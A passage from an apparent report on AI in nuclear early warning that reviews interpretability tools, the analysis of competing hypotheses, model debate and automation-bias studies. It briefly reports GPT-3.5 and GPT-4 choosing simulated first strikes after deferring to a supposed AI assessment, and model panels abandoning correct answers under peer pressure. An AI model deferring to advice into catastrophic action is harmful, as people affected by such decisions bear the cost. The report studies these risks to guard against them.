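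*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to get a readable description of a model's internal activity. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. If the text leaves out something important, the rebuilt snapshot is less accurate, so training rewards informative text. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average snapshot and 1 means rebuilding it perfectly, the trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

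The method has uncovered real causes of model behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The researchers also tested whether the texts described activity that affected the output. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit," they edited the text to describe a mouse, converted the edit back into internal activity and added it to the model. The rhyme changed in roughly half the attempts, which shows a causal but incomplete link.

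The translations can also contain invented details. For example, a passage may mention a dynasty, and the translation may name a king who does not appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighboring words are more likely to be true. Errors of detail would still be dangerous in a nuclear assessment, because an officer may need to know which ship, site or brigade is involved. A translation that correctly indicated "weapons cargo" could still name the wrong vessel.

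The method also would not explain the reflection in the invented case, because it starts from copies of a language model, and an infrared classifier is not a language model. It could help with a model that writes assessments, mainly by giving investigators a lead to check against other evidence.

Other recent tools have similar limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for listing the concepts active in a model's middle layers, partly by discarding noisy readings, but describe the work as preliminary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single components of language models as readable detectors of harmful text. These detectors generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

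Two leading research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. A year later, Lindsey wrote that complete explanations had proved difficult and that Anthropic's team now favored work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic uses tools that do this as a basis for monitoring models in use. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

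### Whether opacity rules out Petrov's skepticism

Several writers argue that opaque software would make it impractical to challenge a warning as Petrov did. The physicist Max Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, points out that leaders can ask a human analyst how he reached a conclusion and dispute his logic or data. With a fully computerized system, they might trust a detailed map of incoming missiles without knowing what data and reasoning produced it. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that people can in principle trace a conventional program from input to output, while the rules in a learned model are spread across a vast set of numbers that nobody can interpret.

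*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that growing opacity will make meaningful oversight impractical, and asks whether military AI would allow the kind of disobedience Petrov showed. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* asserts that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console. There is too little public evidence to support such a broad claim.

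Petrov's case contradicts the argument's assumption that an officer has to find the flaw in a system's reasoning before rejecting its output. He rejected the alarm without knowing why the computer had raised it. According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software after the alarm and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov considered this along with the small number of missiles reported, the unlikelihood of a surprise attack and the system's short record.

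*A Stable Nuclear Future?* quotes Petrov as saying that the system reported the strike with the "highest" confidence, while he put the odds at 50/50. Engineers had presumably written the software as conventional rules that a specialist could read, but this didn't help during the alarm because nobody can audit a large program in a few minutes.

The reply to the opacity argument is therefore right about the model's internal workings. Petrov needed the sensor picture and other evidence beyond the computer's conclusion, and a military can supply these even if its classifier is opaque. But the reply doesn't answer Lin's narrower point that a leader who receives only an automated recommendation has nothing to judge it by. Without the sensor data, the leader would be almost as badly off even if the model were perfectly readable.

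### What outside checks catch and what they miss

In the reflection case, a second viewing angle or a working radar would probably provide evidence against the alarm, whether the classifier was a neural network or a list of rules.

Outside checks can also catch false data. Lin argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 test scenario for a real attack, because realistic test data include everything the sensors would report. This is probably true of an AI that received only the contaminated feed. But officers in 1979 rejected the warning after comparing it with sensor data that had reached them by another route, and software connected to that route could have made the same comparison.

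Even when an outside check works, it may be slow. Podvig describes how, on 13 January 1978, a Soviet radar commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, during a visit by a party official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

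Outside checks also miss some errors. If a classifier wrongly discards a real missile, an officer has no alarm to question. Context can mislead in either direction, as the weaknesses of Petrov's five-missile test show.

An unfamiliar output may also be correct. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* retells a story from the computer scientist Donald Michie about a chess program that used a stored table of moves to defend an endgame. It separated its king and rook in ways that masters found bizarre, and they struggled to beat it. An officer who rejected every output that looked strange would sometimes reject one that was better than the officer's own judgment.

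Explanation methods can find some errors that outside checks miss, but mostly before an alarm occurs. Suppose Shapley values across thousands of past tracks show that a classifier relies heavily on known launch sites. The classifier might then dismiss a missile fired from a mobile launcher in a forest. Engineers could find this flaw in a week of testing, correct it, and give crews a short list of the remaining weaknesses.

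### Fewer errors and fewer visible signs of error

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time. However, the remaining errors might be harder to recognize.

Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms, of which 80 have an obvious flaw, such as an impossible speed, and 20 look too realistic for an officer to reject by appearance. A better system eliminates 76 of the obvious ones and half of the realistic ones. It produces 14 false alarms, 10 of them realistic, so the realistic share has risen from 20% to 71%. The new system is safer overall, but an officer who relies on spotting odd details would recognize a smaller share of the false alarms that remain.

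Fluent text can also hide signs of a fault. In June 1980, the numbers on the screens kept changing and didn't match, which helped officers see that something was broken. A language model given the same numbers might turn them into a tidy paragraph, much as the chatbot in the Chinese ship case produced a report in the standard format. Crews who need such clues should be able to see the inputs before any model rewrites them.

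A better record would also weaken another of Petrov's reasons, his distrust of an unproven system. Operators would have less reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right, and some of their extra trust would be justified. But they could easily trust it too much when attacks are rare. If engineers made the satellite in the earlier worked example ten times less prone to false alarms, its likelihood ratio would rise from 9,900 to 99,000. In calm times, an alarm would still be only about 9% likely to be real.

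### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using only models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, which serve as their own explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, since an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary.

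Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify launches, and that nuclear planners have favored transparent, predictable and verifiable reasoning. SciTec says it has put machine learning throughout its infrared software, which suggests that this preference is weakening.

How much accuracy a readable model loses, if any, depends on the data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up a readable curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. It was at least as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with. They could also see that it had learned a dangerous pattern, in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk. Patients with asthma in the data had survived more often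 because doctors treated them more aggressively. With a similar model for missile warning, engineers could see if it had learned to discount launches from unfamiliar places.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means little on its own. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identified birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The loss was modest, but photographs of birds contain far more detail than a few infrared pixels.

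Small losses in accuracy matter when false tracks are so common. If a readable filter removed 77% of them instead of the 80% reported for Northrop Grumman's filter, crews would have 15% more false tracks to check. A military might accept that in return for a filter it could inspect, unless the readable version also missed more real missiles. A model that uses 40 features may be readable to an engineer who has a few hours to study it, but not to an officer during an alarm.

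Wildfire satellites are a public comparison for warning satellites, because they also look for hot spots in infrared and have to ignore reflected sunlight. *A Contextual Fire Detection Algorithm for Simulated HJ-1B Imagery* lists wet soil, small bodies of water and cirrus cloud as sources of glint. Its rule excludes a pixel if the pixel's red and near-infrared reflectance differ by more than 0.01. Anyone can check that rule, but it needs measurements in two bands that a warning satellite may not record. Researchers are also starting to use learned detectors for wildfires. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) presents a network of less than a megabyte that uses a single infrared band and performs competitively.

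Another readable rule needs only the positions of the sun, the satellite and the bright spot. A study of satellite images of water, *Multiscale Radiometric Stability Analysis of Water Bodies in Multispectral Remote Sensing Imagery*, uses this formula:

cos θg = cos θs cos θv + sin θs sin θv cos φ

θs and θv measure how far the sun and the satellite are from directly overhead, as seen from the spot. φ is the horizontal angle between the satellite's direction and the direction a flat mirror would reflect the sunlight. The result, θg, is the angle between the satellite and the reflected beam. The study discards pixels where θg is 40° or less.

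In the invented case, suppose the sun is 85° from overhead, the satellite is 80° from overhead and φ is 5°. The formula gives an angle of about 7°, so the satellite is almost directly in the path of the reflected light. Software can calculate this instantly, and an officer can easily understand that the sun, the cloud and the satellite line up. An angle of 120° would have made a mirror-like reflection unlikely and strengthened the case that a launch had occurred.

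This rule could run alongside an opaque classifier and label the track "possible reflection". Like the physics check on speed, it should not delete the track, because an attacker could calculate the angle and launch when the software would discard the evidence.

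## Supplying other explanations of the same evidence

An officer who is busy checking whether reflected sunlight caused a missile warning may overlook other harmless explanations. It helps to list the plausible explanations together, each with an observation that would distinguish it from an attack.

### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

No official list of this kind seems to be public. The times in the table are estimates based on past alarms and on when American sensors can first detect a missile, assuming a 30-minute ICBM flight. Deliberate deception means someone has fed false data into the warning system or staged a decoy.

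| Explanation | Most useful observation | How soon after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Working radars track objects heading for the defended territory | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Test or space launch | The path leads to a test range or into orbit and matches an advance notice | Seconds for the notice, about 5 minutes for the path |
| Natural infrared source | A satellite at another angle detects nothing | Under a minute, if one covers the area |
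| Sensor fault | Another sensor covering the same area detects nothing | Under a minute for a satellite, 5 to 15 minutes for a radar |
| Software fault | Sensor readings that bypassed the suspect software show no launch | About a minute |
| Exercise data | The test log, or the crew running the test, accounts for the data | Under a minute, if someone logged the test |
| Deliberate deception | A sensor the adversary could not have reached disagrees | A minute at best, possibly never |

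Some observations test several explanations at once. In November 1979, for example, officers used direct sensor data to reject a warning before they knew its cause. A radar track rules out sunlight and a faulty satellite as explanations, but not a test launch. If a missile is launched from a nearby submarine, data on its radar track and path may arrive too late, so officers would have to rely mainly on checks that take a minute or less.

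The list is also incomplete. The October 1979 radar alarm came from an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which fits none of the seven rows. A real missile might also be aimed at a third country. A display should therefore include a row for "something else," so that ruling out six harmless explanations does not seem to prove the seventh.

ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses" and to name indicators that would make each one more or less likely. It calls this particularly important when an unlikely event could have a high impact, as a nuclear attack would. The directive covers intelligence agencies' products, so it applies to an assessment of an adversary's intentions but apparently not to a sensor crew's launch report. It lets analysts choose their method.

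### Scoring evidence against several explanations

The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from settling on a favorite explanation and looking only for support. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The analyst lists explanations that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, one to a column.
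2. Each item of evidence gets a row.
3. The analyst rates how well each item fits each explanation, for example from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Items that fit every explanation equally well drop out.
5. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. The analyst checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful items, and names future observations that could change it.

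Step 5 ignores positive ratings because evidence that fits one explanation may fit others too.

In this hypothetical case, a satellite reports a single missile rising from a foreign missile field when there is no crisis. The matrix leaves out sensor and software faults to limit its size.

| Evidence | Attack | Test launch | Sunlight | Exercise data | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spot brightens and moves like a rocket | +2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
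| A second satellite also detects it | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| There is only one missile | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The country gave no notice of a test | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exercise log is empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

The matrix shows why sunlight is a poor explanation, but it ranks the explanations badly. Deception comes first because a capable adversary could have faked almost anything, so no evidence counts against it. Ranking explanations by how little evidence counts against them will always favor those vague enough to fit everything.

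Attack and test launch tie in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), even though test launches are common and no country has ever attacked with nuclear missiles. Suppose 1 launch in 100,000 is an attack, the missing notice is ten times more likely in an attack than in a test, and a single missile is ten times more likely in a test than in an attack. The two clues cancel out, so the chance of an attack is still 1 in 100,000. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when the explanations start with very unequal probabilities, as they do here.

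### Experiments on ACH

Controlled experiments give little reason to trust the scores. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to use ACH or no particular technique on six invented cases about gang suspects. The ACH group's judgments were no more logically consistent on any of several tests. The experiment did not measure accuracy directly.

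Karvetski and Mandel also review an earlier trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just trained in ACH. The analysts estimated the chance that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. Their average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The ACH group was also less likely to use the base rates, which are the most important evidence for an officer to consider when judging a nuclear warning.

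In another experiment in their review, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious increased the error. In the invented case, a third satellite running the same software would add another −2 against sunlight but almost no new information.

One result favored ACH. The British analysts who used it were much better at judging which clues were informative (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for those who did not), but their probabilities were no more accurate. All of these experiments used invented cases, and none tested a trained warning crew under a deadline. It probably makes sense for officers to keep asking which observation would distinguish the explanations, but to drop ACH's totals. Software can also rescale an officer's probabilities to add up to 100%. In the British trial, this kind of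 correction cut the average error by about a third.

### A list prepared in advance

Staff can write a list of explanations before any alarm, order it by how often each has occurred, and put the relevant telephone number beside each one. The list is available instantly and crews can practice with it, but it contains only the explanations somebody thought of in advance.

Language models could help staff find missing explanations. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, 103 of them from American accident investigations. They removed the conclusions from the original documents and asked each model to propose explanations worth investigating. Another language model then compared the proposals, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

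Overall, three models' explanations ranked above those drawn from the original documents, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in the accident cases, which are the closest to a false alarm. The comparison rewarded qualities such as breadth and grounding in the facts, so a high rank does not show that a model had found the true cause.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models use structured techniques, including ACH. This raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60; the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. Some models lost points partly because they narrowed their list of candidates too far. An agency should therefore test whether such a technique helps its own model before requiring it.

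### A second model

A second model can classify the same sensor data within seconds, and if it disagrees with the first, the officer has a specific reason to look again. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the classification is right if the two models make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if they were among the more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to tell which one.

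Two missile classifiers trained on the same archive could share errors in the same way, although they are not language models. Suppose a second classifier detects 99% of real missiles and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, its agreement multiplies the odds of a missile by 99. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its agreement only about doubles the odds. Its disagreement would still cut the odds to about a fiftieth of what they were, so a second model is more useful for raising doubts than for confirming a warning.

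Using different developers, training data and sensors would reduce the overlap between the two models' errors. The second model should also produce its answer before it receives the first model's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that a model is more likely to repeat another source's errors when they resemble errors it would have made on its own.

### A model told to argue the opposite

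A language model can write a case against a warning in seconds, and it can use details that no prepared list includes. But a model told to do this will write an equally ready case whether the warning is true or false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how persuasive a false case can be. They recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, some with help from a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final judgments were right. An AI adviser could similarly talk an officer out of believing a correct warning.

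When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern in experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

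If a warning center uses one model to argue against a warning, it should use another to argue for it. Even after seeing both sides, many of the study's participants reached the wrong conclusion. They were members of the public, though, and an officer who can telephone a radar site has better evidence than a well-written argument.

Debate is also slow. Each task in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, more than a third of an ICBM's flight time. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of up to 100 words. A person can read 600 words in two or three minutes, but that is still a long time during an alarm. A single exchange of two sentences per side might be short enough, though neither experiment tested one.

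The results were much less encouraging when models judged the debate, although using them would save time. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them deliberate in panels of three. A copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of different models did better, and in them a lone correct judge was less likely to change its answer than a lone incorrect one. If a system uses several models, the officer should see the answer each one gave before conferring with the others.

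### Devil's advocates in a conference

An AI devil's advocate may be more useful for getting people to share information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, much as each command post in a warning conference may have data the others have not received. In some groups, a language model that did not know the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early.

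Groups with the model chose the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. When the model addressed the whole group, members also shared more of the facts that no one else in the group had. The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate role contributed, because the model always had all three roles. The groups without the model also had no facilitator, so a trained officer chairing the conference might do as well as the model.

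Rank can also suppress doubts. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior." When an AI offered counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and presented them as its own. Juniors participated more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

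In a warning conference, disguising the source of a doubt would also remove useful information. A radar operator's doubt carries weight because the operator has seen the data, and other officers may discount the same doubt if it seems to come from a chatbot. The AI could raise general objections while officers report their own observations.

Junior participants' reactions varied in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). One felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," while another doubted the AI was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same. The paper proposes that too many challenges overload a group and worsen its decisions, but it did not test this.

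### Evidence without a recommendation

The software could also show competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe such systems in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. For a warning, the display might list "the spot moves like a rocket" as evidence for both an attack and a test launch, and "the sun, the cloud and the satellite line up" as evidence for sunlight.

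In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared AI recommendations with AI-supplied evidence that came without a recommendation. They asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. A recommendation led people to answer yes on weaker evidence, while people who received only evidence kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but decisions took 48.5 seconds on average without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one.

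In a warning center, accepting weaker evidence for "yes" would mean believing more false alarms. An extra 20 seconds seems worth spending to avoid that, if the effect carries over from word puzzles.

However, an experiment with experts under time pressure favored recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to decide on treatment for 12 simulated patients. Clinicians made more correct decisions with both an AI summary of the evidence and a recommendation than they did without AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant either. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

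The clinicians resemble warning officers more than people solving word puzzles do, but there were only 35 of them, and the simulated recommendations were only occasionally wrong. The timing may also have helped, because the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view and could use it as a check. A warning display could likewise show the tracks and competing explanations a few seconds before the model's label.

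### When looking for alternatives does harm

A long list of explanations delays confirming a warning as well as rejecting it. If each explanation takes 30 seconds to check, one officer needs three and a half minutes to check seven explanations and ten minutes to check 20. Staff can divide the work, but somebody still has to combine the answers. The screen should show an explanation only if an observation could arrive in time to test it and the result could change what the commander does. The rest can stay in a longer list for investigators.

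The way a list divides the possibilities can also bias the officer. The British analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, which is typical when people judge several possibilities separately. If a display splits harmless causes into six rows and gives an attack only one, the officer may overestimate the total probability of harmless causes. Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% would not fix this, because the six inflated figures would still make up too much of the total. The officer should first compare the chance of an attack with that of all other causes combined, then consider which of those causes is most likely.

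An adversary that knew crews routinely looked for innocent explanations could supply one. It could announce a missile test and attack during the announced period, or break into a network and add a false entry to the exercise log. It could also stage several odd but harmless events at once, so that crews spent their time explaining them.

To guard against this, officers should accept a harmless explanation only if it accounts for the details of the warning. A notice of one missile flying to a test range does not explain three missiles on a path toward North America. The notice also comes from the country that might be attacking, so a radar track showing where the missile is going is much better evidence than the notice. If officers suspect that the warning comes from exercise data, they can call the crew running the test on a separate line and ask them to stop it. If the missiles remain on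 the screen after the test stops, the test was not their only source.

Someone who wanted to provoke a war could remove the innocent explanation for a warning. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket apparently failed to reach the Russian radar crews by accident, and a saboteur could delete such a notice deliberately. A missing notice is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the crew should ask the office that receives notices whether one has arrived.

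## What people do with machine advice under time pressure

An officer can have the sensor data, the source record, the stated uncertainty and a list of other explanations on the screen and still accept the machine's answer without using any of them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing an event because the system raised no alert is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

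*A Stable Nuclear Future?* argued in 2019 that users could surrender their judgment to a warning system in a crisis. No public experiment seems to have tested this on missile-warning crews. The available evidence comes from studies of students, cadets, soldiers, doctors and members of the public.

### Following wrong advice

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, is the experiment closest in subject to a warning center's work. It put 113 people through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment they believed came from a language model. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the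 indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67% chance of an attack and recommended a strike.

Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI. Among those whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1% launched. These percentages imply 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

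Tao had no group that received the same advice from a person, so participants may have deferred to the AI as they would to any adviser. The AI's assessment also used only the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves. A real system might use data the officer hasn't seen, which would make deferring more reasonable and errors harder to notice.

The same survey produced a similar pattern when given to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the survey's last crisis, neither model launched without the AI's advice. With that advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are now old, but the result is another reason for a second model to answer independently.

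In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested far more people on a simpler task. The 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

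Reliance on the AI rose with knowledge of AI and then fell. People with the least knowledge and experience had a 20% predicted chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a middling background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, but the pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on it more.

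Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% predicted chance of switching to its answer, against 18.2% for the survey group. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

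Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain it, since people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two choices. The predicted figures adjust for practice scores, but the groups took the survey three years apart, which could also have affected the results.

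Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept an answer the AI had just confirmed. The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the analysis covers 516 rounds. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four ninths of them, which makes only about 524 rounds in total. If the description were right, the AI would almost never have agreed with a cadet's first answer in those rounds.

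Aversion was stronger in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants made targeting decisions with a replica of a real AI system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

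The result may not carry over to missile warning. Someone who doubts a targeting system can decline to strike, which is the cautious choice. An officer who doubts a missile warning may be leaving the country open to attack, so doubting it is not clearly the cautious choice. The result is also based on a comparison of approval rates, which show whom participants trusted but not whether they caught errors.

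Trained people do follow wrong machine advice in practice. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and Chatham House notes that human operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two of these accidents, which killed three people, partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes from its aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

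None of these experiments tested errors of omission, in which people miss events that the automation fails to report. These errors matter for missile warning because filters may discard tracks before anyone sees them. In a 1999 flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students with an automated monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to report than students who watched the gauges without one. People also miss rare events when they work without automation. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images like those from baggage scanners missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one. They missed 30% when one image in 100 did, and real attacks are far rarer than that.

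### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation that mainly makes advice more convincing will lead people to accept more advice, including wrong advice. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

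Such an explanation can still improve the average result. Suppose there are two possible answers, and people accept right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. An explanation raises both figures by 10 points. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, people's correct answers rise from 77 to 85. But in the earlier example, only about 1 in 100 satellite alarms in calm times was real. At that rate, correct answers fall from about 50 to about 40. An explanation that performed well in ordinary tests could make officers worse at rejecting false alarms.

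Explanations work better when they make the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in 2023 in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference. In hard ones, people followed wrong advice less often when checking the AI's reasoning was easier than solving the maze. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

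The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar effect in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people labeling data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favorably. This is a reason to give officers explanations that they can check with one call to a radar site, rather than lists of feature contributions.

The broadest evidence comes from reviews that pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the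 AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

The same researchers have since updated it in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

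This time, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also measured the gain against people working alone, so it could have come from people accepting more advice from an AI that was usually right, as in the arithmetic above, without catching more of its errors.

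The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to drafting intelligence assessments than to classifying missiles. It also relies heavily on automation, since the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Most experiments measured average performance on routine tasks, but a warning center needs people mainly for the rare case in which the machine is badly wrong, so a negative g does not mean that a military should remove the officer.

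### What time pressure changes

Time pressure may affect how far people follow wrong advice more than how often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates, and in each session half the images had a time limit. AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

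The experts' final estimates gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more weight under time pressure than without it. A standard measure of this pull is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

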